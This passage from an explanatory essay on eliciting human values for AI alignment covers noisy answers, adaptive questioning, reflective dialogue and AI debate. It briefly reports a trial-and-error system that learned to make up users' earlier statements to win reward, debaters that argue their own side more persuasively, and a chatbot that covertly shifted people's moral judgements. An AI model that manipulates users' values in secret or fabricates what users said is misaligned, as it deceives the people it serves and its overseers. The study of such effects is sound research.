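For each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues measured *stability*, the share of a person's answers that matched the answer they gave more often. It can't fall below 50%. In the second study, stability was above 98% for all three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. For the three controversial pairs it was between 86% and 88%, so people departed from their usual answer about one time in eight. Only 5 of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

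(Stability is a different measure from agreement between two sessions. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time would agree with herself in only about 76% of pairs of sessions, if her slips are independent.)

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the hard case above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain them either, since one of the easy pairs differed in just as many features as the hard ones. Boerstler and colleagues also scored the patients using each respondent's own weights, and found that answers were less stable when the two scores were closer. They caution that this evidence is not causal, but it is what the answer model predicts, since a small gap makes an answer close to a coin toss.

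Close calls are the questions that show how much a person values one thing compared with another, but they are also where her answers are least reliable. If the system asks only easy questions, it will get consistent answers but learn little about her trade-offs.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to 60 answers. Even when a fixed rule generated the answers without error, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. The gap between 80% and 89% suggests that people's way of deciding changes somewhat between sessions, though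 by less than the 80% figure alone implies.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, examined what kind of change this is in 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, and again more often on harder pairs. The models fitted to each session also differed more as more time passed. Some participants came to use fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, predictions had error rates 5 to 16% higher than for stable people, and the errors grew over time.

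A single stability score doesn't distinguish a lasting change in someone's answers from constant switching. Suppose one respondent picks the shorter week in her first five sessions and the higher income in her next five, while another alternates between them. Both are 50% stable, but the first may have learned something and the second may not care much either way. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but choices alone often can't show the cause. A respondent who starts to consider fewer features may have worked out which ones matter, or may be saving effort in the fourth hour of answering questions about kidney patients.

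### Whether there is a preference to find

The discussion so far has assumed that the respondent has a preference and that her answers reflect it imperfectly. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and found reasons to doubt this assumption. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets the allocation rules. They first said which features should count, then judged three pairs of patients and explained their reasoning. Two of the pairs came from the work of Boerstler and colleagues.

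Four of the 20 participants changed a view they had stated earlier, usually while explaining it. One had ruled out considering how many hours a patient could work after the transplant, then used it as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their minds. Keswani and colleagues describe this as people constructing their preferences as they go. The sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of how common this is, and the interviewer's repeated requests for reasons may have caused some of the changes.

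The interviews also cast doubt on how the standard model calculates the gap. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a fixed weight per unit. One cared whether a patient had any dependants, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others counted dependants only if they were young. Another participant chose a patient with ten years to gain because ten years could be the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult".

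If a model leaves out a rule that a respondent follows, it will treat the choices that rule produces as noise. Suppose a respondent always takes a free day over money when the day falls in the school holidays, and always takes the money when it doesn't. If the day falls in the holidays in half the questions, but the model has no feature for holidays, her choices will look evenly split and the model will represent her as indifferent, even though she is perfectly consistent and cares a good deal about which option she gets.

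In a 1991 paper on eliciting values, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised a more basic doubt about whether people already have the values that a question tries to elicit. He described a range of positions. At one end, people have a ready answer to any precisely worded question. At the other, they have a few basic values and have to work out what those imply for anything unfamiliar. In between, they have views that are coherent but incomplete. Which position is right depends on the topic. People are more likely to have a formed view when they know the choice from experience, have lived with the results and have heard others discuss it.

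A questioner who wrongly assumes that people have formed views gets precise records of answers they made up on the spot. If he wrongly assumes that they have no view, he may talk them out of it with explanations meant to help. In the automation case, a parent who has worked both four and five days a week probably has a formed view about working Fridays, but hardly anyone has one about an economy in which most people's work is unnecessary.

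Paul Slovic, also a psychologist, argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference in the course of answering, and that the form of the question affects what they build. His main evidence was the *preference reversal*, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had reported in 1971. One pair of bets from this research, with casino chips as the stakes, was:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
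|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips | 9 chips |
| **Bet B** | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips | 9 chips |

People first chose which of two bets they would rather play. Later they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. If both answers came from one stored utility, anyone who chose A should also have asked more for A. People chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% set a higher price on B. Among those who had chosen A, 87% still priced B higher.

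Random slips don't explain this. If the choices split evenly, the figures imply that about 89% of those who chose B also priced it higher. So knowing which bet a person chose barely helps predict which one she would price higher. Slovic's explanation is that asking for a price in chips draws attention to the 79 chips, and people start from that number and don't come down far enough. When they choose, they give more weight to the good chance of winning. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the reversal was a product of the psychologists' methods, but they found it in their own experiments too.

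The same could happen with the working week. Suppose a respondent is asked what pay rise would be as good as a free day and says 20%, but then chooses the free day over a 25% rise. Her first answer implies that she should prefer the rise. A system that used only prices would recommend a higher income to her, while one that used only choices would recommend the shorter week. Changing *b* doesn't solve this, because she may give the same two answers every time.

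Even so, the participants in the kidney studies gave the same answer to the easy pairs almost every time, so their values were stable enough to decide those cases. People seem to have fairly firm views about what counts for and against an option, but much less firm views about how much of one thing is worth how much of another. If so, the system should store a range for that exchange rate. It could also use reflective dialogue, showing the respondent her two answers and asking which she stands by.

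### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer more as the answer model assumes, whereas designers usually adjust the model to fit people. Their participants compared pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50.

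People can mean different things by a "better" path. If they add up the points within each path, they will favour one that picks up a coin, even if the vehicle ends up no closer to its destination. If they judge how far each path departs from the best possible decisions, they will favour one that heads for the destination. Both rules can use the logistic formula above, with a different quantity as the gap. The difference is clear when someone wins a lottery, because the outcome is good but buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

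Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught all participants the points, then tried to move their answers towards one rule or the other in three ways.

- **Showing the figures.** Participants saw the relevant score for each path. Their answers fitted the chosen rule significantly better than those of a comparison group, whichever rule it was. This needs the true scores, which nobody has outside an experiment.
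- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the scores and practised with feedback. Their answers also fitted the chosen rule better. When others took the same training and then judged paths in a new setting, the effect carried over for adding up points but not for judging decisions, perhaps because the second calculation had tired them out.
- **Rewording the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another. With nine people per group, the effect was small, and significant only for the first wording.

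Answers that fit a rule more closely did not always help the system learn the right values. People trained to add up points gave answers that matched that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to move people towards a third rule instead moved them significantly towards judging decisions.

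Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. This claim is reasonable for their experiment, because they gave participants the values in advance. It is harder to make about a respondent asked about her working week, since nobody has a list of her true values to compare with the result. If she has a settled view but doesn't know whether the question is about next year or her whole life, telling her which helps to measure that view. But if she is still forming a view, a lesson in adding up gains and losses may teach her to ignore a promise to her children, because it has no number attached.

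To check whether training changes people's values or only how they express them, the questioner could train one group to judge outcomes and another to judge decisions, interpret each group's answers with the matching model, and compare the values the system learns. If training changed only how people express themselves, the two sets of learned values should lead to roughly the same policies. If the policies differ, training has probably shaped the values, or at least one of the models is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers under several rules, but their reason is that each contains information the others lack.

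### Warning signs and remedies

In the automation case, the questioner can build most of the checks into the questions. Each respondent makes the main choice in three sessions over two weeks, with the options in a different order each time. One session includes a question with an obvious answer, such as whether she would accept a pay cut with nothing in return. In another, the questioner asks what pay rise would be as good as the free day. At the end, the questioner shows her any answers that conflict.

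| Warning sign | What it may mean | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She gets an obvious question wrong | She misread it or wasn't paying attention | Discard the session and check the wording; don't infer that she has strange values |
| Her answers go back and forth | The options are close for her, or she is guessing | Ask in several sessions, offer "no preference", and record a small or uncertain gap |
| Her answers change once and stay changed | She may have learned something or changed her mind | Ask what changed, and use the later answers if she stands by the reason |
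| She considers fewer features in each session | She may be tired, or may have worked out what matters | Shorten the sessions and ask whether she meant to drop the others |
| Her answers are stable, but a neutral wording reverses them | The first wording biased her every time | Test several wordings on separate groups before relying on any of them |
| Her choice and her price disagree | She is constructing the trade-off as she answers | Ask both ways and store a range |
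| The model fails on one kind of case and works elsewhere | It lacks a feature or rule that she uses | Ask for her reason and add it to the model |
| Groups trained to answer differently seem to have different values | The training shaped their views, or one of the answer models is wrong | Compare both with an untrained group, and don't use the trained answers alone |
| Each person is consistent but people differ from one another | They disagree, and a model with a single set of values will call this noise | Keep their answers separate until someone decides how to combine them |

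## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

Repeated questions and attention checks make answers more trustworthy, but they also make the interview longer, and respondents who get tired answer carelessly or give up. A system can manage with fewer questions if it chooses each one based on the answers it already has.

### How the loop works

The system repeats four steps:

1. It lists what the respondent might value most and gives each possibility a probability.
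2. For every question it could ask, it works out how the probabilities would change after each possible answer, and scores the question.
3. It asks the question with the highest score.
4. It updates the probabilities using its answer model, then returns to step 2 or stops.

In the opening example, the system went through this loop once and had only one question to ask. Suppose it now has two to choose from. Question A asks whether the respondent would rather have more free time or a higher income. Question B asks whether she would rather have equal sharing of the gains or a higher income. The figures in this example are invented.

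| What matters most to her | Probability | Chance of answering "free time" to A | Chance of answering "equal sharing" to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Equal sharing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

One way to score a question is by its *expected information gain*, the amount by which it should reduce the system's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers:

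gain = *H*(now) − Σ *P*(answer) × *H*(after that answer)

*H* is the uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the probabilities of the hypotheses. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the three probabilities in the table give 1.5 bits.

The respondent will answer "free time" to A with probability 0.6. If she does, the probabilities of free time, income and equal sharing become 0.75, 0.04 and 0.21, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty. If she answers "income", they become 0.13, 0.56 and 0.31, which leaves 1.37 bits. The weighted average is 1.13 bits, so the expected gain from asking A is 0.37 bits. The same calculation for B gives 0.27 bits.

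Her answer to B is harder to predict than her answer to A, because the system puts the odds at even for B and 60 to 40 for A. But half of the possible respondents it considers care most about free time and would answer B by tossing a coin. Much of the uncertainty about B is therefore unrelated to her values. A good question is one that people with different values would answer differently.

*Value of information* is the other way to score a question, and it measures how much the question should improve the decision:

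value = Σ *P*(answer) × (best expected score after that answer) − (best expected score now)

Suppose the government has ruled out higher incomes, so the system can back only free time or equal sharing. It scores 1 if its choice matches what matters most to the respondent and 0 otherwise. Without asking anything, it would back free time, with an expected score of 0.5. If it asks A and she answers "free time", it still backs free time, and its expected score is 0.75. If she answers "income", it switches to equal sharing, and its expected score is 0.31. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.575, so asking A raises the expected score by 0.075.

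Question B is worth nothing because, although the system would learn something about her, her answer can't change what it does. Whichever answer she gives, free time keeps its probability of 0.5 and equal sharing never rises above 0.45, so the system chooses free time.

Value of information is therefore the better score when the system knows which decision it has to make. If her answers will train a reward model that other people use for decisions nobody has listed yet, expected information gain is safer because it also counts information that has no use today.

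B can also become useful later. If the respondent answers "income" to A, asking B raises the expected score from 0.31 to 0.34, because a second "income" would change the choice back to free time. A system that looks only one question ahead can miss questions that are useful in combination. Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows very quickly.

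### From pregnancy tests to news articles

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied value of information to advice on prenatal testing. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a woman feels about both. Doctors had often ignored this and recommended testing to all women over 35. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask each woman to score.

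The system started with probabilities estimated from other women's utility functions. It used standard gamble questions, which ask a person to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Interviewers usually keep changing the odds for one outcome until the person is indifferent, then move to the next outcome. This system instead asked about whichever outcome and odds had the highest value of information, and could switch outcomes after every answer.

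Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, it needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the age they assumed for the woman. On a scale from 0 to 1, its advice was on average 0.01 to 0.04 worse than the best advice for her, and 0.28 worse in the worst case. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the worst loss to 0.087.

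Most of the questions were also easy. The first was on average 0.41 away from the odds at which the woman would have been indifferent, far from the close choices on which people contradict themselves. This was fortunate, because the system treated every answer as certain, and one wrong answer could have permanently ruled out her true values. The test used recorded functions, whose answers contained no errors, so it could not show how often this would happen.

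A similar problem arises in robotics, where people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or to say how many points one deserves. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore had people compare behaviours instead. Their system used a continuous space of reward functions rather than a short list. It generated the two behaviours itself and chose the comparison that would remove the most volume from that space. In driving simulations, it found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not generate new ones. Sadigh and colleagues then tried it with real people.

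These methods need someone to decide in advance which features of the options might matter. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave that job to GPT-4. Their method, OPEN, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the topic, lists ten features that people may care about, and ranks them.
2. The system invents many possible respondents, each with a weight for every feature. Their weights vary more for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
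3. It considers comparisons between options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question, with an example of each option.
5. After the answer, the system gives more weight to the invented respondents who would probably have answered the same way, and generates a new set that resembles them.
6. To predict the person's choice between two new options, it averages over the invented respondents.

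For the working week, one comparison might be between "free Fridays and shorter hospital waits" and "higher pay and longer holidays".

About 40 people tried each version of the method. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between 15 pairs of New York Times articles. Handa and colleagues scored each version by how much and how early its predictions of those choices improved. The comparisons that OPEN chose led to better predictions than those GPT-4 chose without the calculation. The weighted model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. But predictions became significantly worse when participants had to read the raw lists of features without GPT-4's wording.

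GPT-4's free-form questions did far better than comparisons when GPT-4 also made the predictions, but OPEN as a whole still did better than the free-form questions. One participant complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another complained that it kept repeating a question.

Handa and colleagues also had people rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted people's choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. People may know that they care more about politics than sport without knowing how much more, and their choices between articles depend on the size of that difference.

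### Starting from what other people value

GPT-4's ranking gave OPEN only a rough estimate of what people might want. Newer methods learn more from other people's answers before questioning the respondent. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on complete profiles of what users want from an AI assistant. People who want detailed explanations, for instance, often want worked examples too, so one answer also changes the system's predictions about preferences it never asks about.

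They tested it on simulated users who each cared about only two to four criteria and answered five questions. The assistant's responses matched the users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that learned to ask questions by trial and error. Most of the improvement came from using information about which preferences go together. Choosing the questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation.

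The simulated users gave minimal answers, which Bose and colleagues defend as realistic. When the researchers tried more cooperative simulated users, the trial-and-error system learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them. A real person would probably have objected, so results from simulated respondents warrant some caution.

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) extended OPEN more directly in *GUIDE*. Their system draws its starting probabilities from a survey of real investors and can choose among comparisons and several other kinds of question. It then recommends one of 75 investment portfolios to a simulated client. They measured *regret*, which is how much less the recommended portfolio is worth to the client than the best one available. After one question, average regret was 0.28 for GUIDE and 0.68 for OPEN. After five, it was 0.04 for GUIDE, over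 90% lower than for OPEN.

Part of this gap may come from the language models, since GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 while OPEN used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. But a version of GUIDE that could ask only comparison questions started with the same regret as the full version. Versions without the survey data, the ability to discover new concerns, or both started with regret above 0.44. As in the work of Bose and colleagues, information about people in general made a large difference.

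A system that starts with a strong assumption can misjudge people with unusual views. Suppose most respondents who want a shorter week also want equal sharing. The system may then assume that the next person who wants a shorter week also wants equal sharing, and not ask her about it. If she is one of the few who oppose equal sharing, the system will be confidently wrong about her view. It could ask more questions of respondents whose answers don't fit the general pattern well.

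A system can also choose questions without using probabilities. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* compared ways to choose questions that reduce the largest regret a recommendation could still cause. This suits cases where nobody trusts the starting probabilities, but it can let an unlikely possibility influence the questions as much as a likely one.

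### When clever questions do worse than random ones

Adaptive questioning works best if the respondent behaves as the system assumes. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined what happens when she doesn't. (In *active learning*, a system chooses which examples to ask about.) They simulated respondents who compared pairs of cases with 3 to 15 features, and checked how well the system predicted 1,000 further choices. They tested random questions against two adaptive methods, the better of which used expected information gain.

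Some simulated respondents changed their values partway through, for instance by ignoring every feature except the most important one to save effort. With five features, the better adaptive method usually recovered and overtook random questions within 10 or 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, it often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because it had chosen its questions to suit values the respondent no longer held.

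Other respondents followed rules that the system could not represent, such as considering whether a patient is over 50 but not the exact age, or used a feature that its model did not include. The more the model differed from how the respondent decided, the less the system gained by choosing questions.

The effect of noise depended on its source. If respondents weighed the features consistently, the better adaptive method kept its advantage even when they often made mistakes in answering. It had almost no advantage if their weights varied from one question to the next.

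These are simulations, but many real participants in the kidney studies used thresholds or shifted their weights between sessions. For choices like theirs, a designer should not assume that adaptive questions will beat random ones.

Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight, or letting the system consider more kinds of rule, but a designer has to know which problem to expect. A simpler precaution is to choose some questions at random. If the system suddenly predicts those answers badly, the person's values may have changed. Random questions also remain useful if someone later replaces the model, whereas questions chosen for the old model may miss information the new one needs.

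### When to stop

The simplest rule is to ask a fixed number of questions, but then someone with firm, ordinary views gets as long an interview as someone who is hard to predict. Chajewska and colleagues' system stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation is small enough. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* sets out a different principle, that a system can safely ignore information when the burden of obtaining it outweighs the improvement to the decision.

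The two rules can give different results. In the worked example, the expected loss is the chance that the respondent would have preferred the policy the system didn't choose. Suppose the system has asked A and has only B left to ask.

| Her answer to A | What the system backs | Expected loss | Value of asking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free time" | Free time | 0.21 | 0 |
| "Income" | Equal sharing | 0.13 | 0.03 |

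If the system stops once the expected loss is below 0.15, it asks B only after "free time", when B can't help. If it stops when the next question is worth less than 0.02, it asks B only after "income". The second rule makes better use of her time. But the system should still report a high expected loss, because the recommendation could easily be wrong even when no useful questions remain.

A computerised exam often stops once it has estimated a person's ability precisely enough. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule of this kind with its own, using recorded answers from Americans and Britons to the World Values Survey. Its system scores each question by how much it should help predict the answers to other questions, and stops when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the first one. It stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and achieved 94% of the improvement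 in predictions that the person's full set of answers would have given. The exam rule stopped after about 7 questions and achieved only 31%, or 42% with the best threshold. It placed each person on a single scale, and knowing someone's precise position on one scale doesn't help much in predicting their views on both religion and immigration.

The 94% is less impressive than it sounds. Xu and colleagues' system was only 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the best version of the exam rule. If both percentages are shares of the same improvement, using all of a person's answers improved accuracy by only about three points. The respondents had also filled in the ordinary survey, so the test could not show whether people answer more carefully when they expect only eight questions.

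More questions can make a recommendation worse. For two of the five simulated investors, the full version of GUIDE reached its lowest regret early and then fluctuated, while the version that asked only comparisons kept improving and ended with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues think some late questions looked informative but disturbed a good estimate. GUIDE normally stops once its ranking of the options has been stable for several rounds, but they turned this rule off for this test.

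A designer can include fatigue in the score. Chajewska and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for difficult questions and note that answering a second question about the same outcome is easier than returning to an earlier one. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) multiplies the expected information gain by the chance that people will answer, which the system learns as it goes. If 60% of people would answer A and 95% would answer B, A's score falls from 0.37 to 0.22 bits and B's from 0.27 to 0.25, so the system would ask B.

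Fukuda and Inoue tested this only in simulations, and their system learns nothing about preferences from a skipped question. A real respondent may skip A because she dislikes both options, which the ministry needs to know. Stopping also need not be final, since a system can keep asking people questions after they start to use it.

### Values that are not on the list

All these calculations rely on the system's own list of what the respondent might value. Suppose she is a nurse who cares most that people rather than machines look after patients. Neither A nor B has anything to do with this, so she answers both more or less at random. After four of each, with two answers each way, the system gives free time a probability of 0.64, equal sharing 0.32 and income 0.04, so it backs free time. An update only moves probability between values on the list, so a value that isn't there stays at zero however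 many questions she answers.

The system can at least detect that something is wrong. Someone answering at random would be about ten times as likely to give her eight answers as a respondent drawn from the mix it expected. If it had started by giving a "none of these" option a 5% probability, that probability would now be 34%. But it still couldn't tell whether she was thinking of her patients, had no opinion, or had stopped reading.

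Sometimes the answers give no sign that a value is missing. The nurse may think that a shorter week would force hospitals to hire more people, and so answer "free time" whenever the system asks question A. Three such answers raise the probability of free time to 92%. If the hospital then covers the free Fridays with machines, the system will have recommended a policy she would have fought.

She needs a chance to mention it in her own words. GUIDE searches what people write for concerns missing from its list and can add them during the conversation. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with a simulated investor who cared about sustainability. Among versions that asked only for comparisons and started from the survey data, the one that could add concerns removed 24% of the initial regret per round up to its best recommendation, compared with about 1% for the one that couldn't.

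However, GUIDE accepts a new concern only if the features already recorded for every option can express it. A catalogue of investments may record sustainability, but a description of the shorter week that covers only pay, hours and waiting times leaves out who looks after patients. The people who write the descriptions therefore need the nurse's answer, so that they can find out how each policy would affect her ward and add that information.

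## Helping people work out what they value without steering them

The nurse could add her concern for patients to the system's list because she already knew she had it. But many respondents have no settled view about an economy that needs little human work, and form one as they answer. Good questions can help them do this carefully, but the same kinds of question can also push them towards a conclusion someone else has chosen.

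An interviewer can start with answers that conflict, such as those of the respondent who said a free day was worth a 20% pay rise but turned down 25% to keep it. When asked why, she may state a principle, which the interviewer can test with an unfamiliar case. For instance, if she thinks people should keep what they earn, the interviewer can ask whether that includes money a machine earns while its owner sleeps. At the end, the interviewer reads back what she seems to value and asks her to correct it. If the goal is reflective equilibrium, several rounds of this might bring her closer to it.

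The respondent can also supply the cases herself. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 researchers who use language models in their work to keep a diary of moments when a model's response didn't fit, noting what they had wanted, what the model did instead and how they reacted. In workshops two weeks later, the participants worked out which of their values had been at risk, such as research integrity or sustainability. The workshops explored how people want to take part in alignment and did not measure whether anyone's values became clearer. Still, people often notice that something is wrong before they can say why, so a diary like this would give a respondent her own examples to start from.

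### A dialogue that becomes a reward model

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built reflective questioning into a system that learns one person's values. The person criticises an AI agent's behaviour and discusses her criticisms with a language model. A language model then uses the record of that conversation to judge new behaviour on her behalf.

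In their first study, the agent moved around a small grid with four orchards, each owned by a different agent. It could pick apples or collect garbage, and participants decided whether it was behaving respectfully. The system works as follows:

1. It sorts recorded episodes of behaviour into groups and picks the most typical episode from each.
2. The person says whether each of these episodes is respectful, and why.
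3. A language model guesses which features she is using, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others that she could consider.
4. She explains why each feature does or doesn't matter to her. If her idea of respect has changed, she returns to step 2.
5. The model predicts her verdict on a separate set of episodes and asks her about the one it is least sure of. It repeats this until it is sure enough about all of them.
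6. To judge any new episode, the model reads the whole conversation and chooses the more probable label.

In step 5, the system measures how unsure it is from the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels:

uncertainty = 1 − |*p*(respectful) − *p*(disrespectful)|

If the model gives 0.9 and 0.1 for one episode, and 0.55 and 0.45 for another, the uncertainties are 0.2 and 0.9, so the system asks about the second episode.

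Blair and colleagues tested this with 21 people who judged respect and 9 who judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, adapted from the Moral Machine. To save time, they limited each person to one round of each loop. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 cases. The researchers tested on 20 of these and used the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison. A second comparison gave the language model the person's verdicts and explanations but left out the discussion in steps 3 and 4.

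| Method | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with explanations but no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Best network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Best network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The figures for respect are adjusted for the fact that one label was more common than the other. Guessing would score 50%.)

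The dialogue improved predictions by 9 and 12 percentage points, although the second figure is uncertain because it comes from only nine people. Personal models mattered most for respect, because participants disagreed about what it meant. They used 12 different features between them, and only two people used the same set. Participants agreed more about the car dilemmas, where ordinary training on 30 labels did better than the dialogue.

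The dialogue needed only four to six examples from each person, but it took 16 to 18 minutes on average, while people labelled all 50 cases in 12 to 14 minutes. So the method doesn't save respondents time, and its main advantage would have to be that it improves their thinking.

Seven of the 21 participants in the first study went back to revise their idea of respect, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed what they looked for. Blair and colleagues consider this a benefit of reflection, and it may be. But participants labelled the test cases only after the dialogue. If someone adopted a feature because the system suggested it, she would then use it in her labels, and correct predictions of those labels would count in the system's favour. The 9-point gain may therefore come partly from learning what people valued and partly from influencing it. Collecting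 labels before the dialogue as well would help separate the two effects.

### Debate as an aid to judgement

A respondent who talks to one adviser can't tell which arguments the adviser has left out. The debate proposal in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds an opponent that has a reason to mention them. Two AI systems propose different answers to a question and argue in turn. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and that system wins. Developers train both systems to win, in the hope that the best way to win is to be honest and helpful.

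Irving and Askell's example is a debate about where someone should go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand. She doesn't need to hear every possible argument either, because a skilled debater would choose its most promising objection. If that one fails, the others would probably fail too.

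This depends on how the judge responds to arguments. If she has a bias but gives it up when a debater points it out, debate can improve her judgement. If she likes to hear her bias confirmed, the debater that confirms it wins, and training reinforces that behaviour. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves a judge's verdicts above some threshold of ability and makes them worse below it. They called this an intuition and didn't know which side of the threshold people are on.

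AI systems could not hold such debates in 2019, so Irving and Askell tried a few informal ones between people. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the dishonest expert after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate, which fixed the problem.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues later ran the experiment with AI debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after a session with AI. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side picked at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and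 fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with the single adviser.

When the single adviser disagreed with the judge, the judge often switched sides, especially if the adviser was arguing for the truth. Judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time, and judges who were right still switched to the falsehood 51% of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 people, using debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technical developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which is still not far above a coin toss, and did not improve after a session with a single adviser. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not help.

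The worry about bias also has support. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed the reasons judges gave for their verdicts in debates designed to exploit a bias. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but no type of reasoning protected judges from the bias. Only a small number of judges used each type.

All these judges faced questions with a correct answer. Whether free time matters more than income has no known correct answer, so nobody can check whether a debate about it helped. The two sides may also be unequal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions and found that a model argues more persuasively for positions it already holds. If the model behind both debaters favours equal sharing, it will argue that side more persuasively.

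Debate therefore seems most useful for the factual parts of a choice about values. In the automation case, two systems could argue about whether a shorter week would lengthen hospital waits, and the respondent would then decide how much a longer wait matters. Irving and Askell also suggest asking which option a person prefers *in light of* a particular argument. Recording the argument with her answer would let someone later check whether the argument was good.

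### How five minutes can change a moral judgement

Debate at least makes the attempt to persuade obvious. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that hid its aim. Fifty-three people at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

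After rating each act, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. It tried to make her more lenient if she had rated the act above 5 and stricter if she had rated it below 5, and it picked a direction at random if she had given exactly 5. For the other four acts, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether she preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven participants rated all the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

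| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

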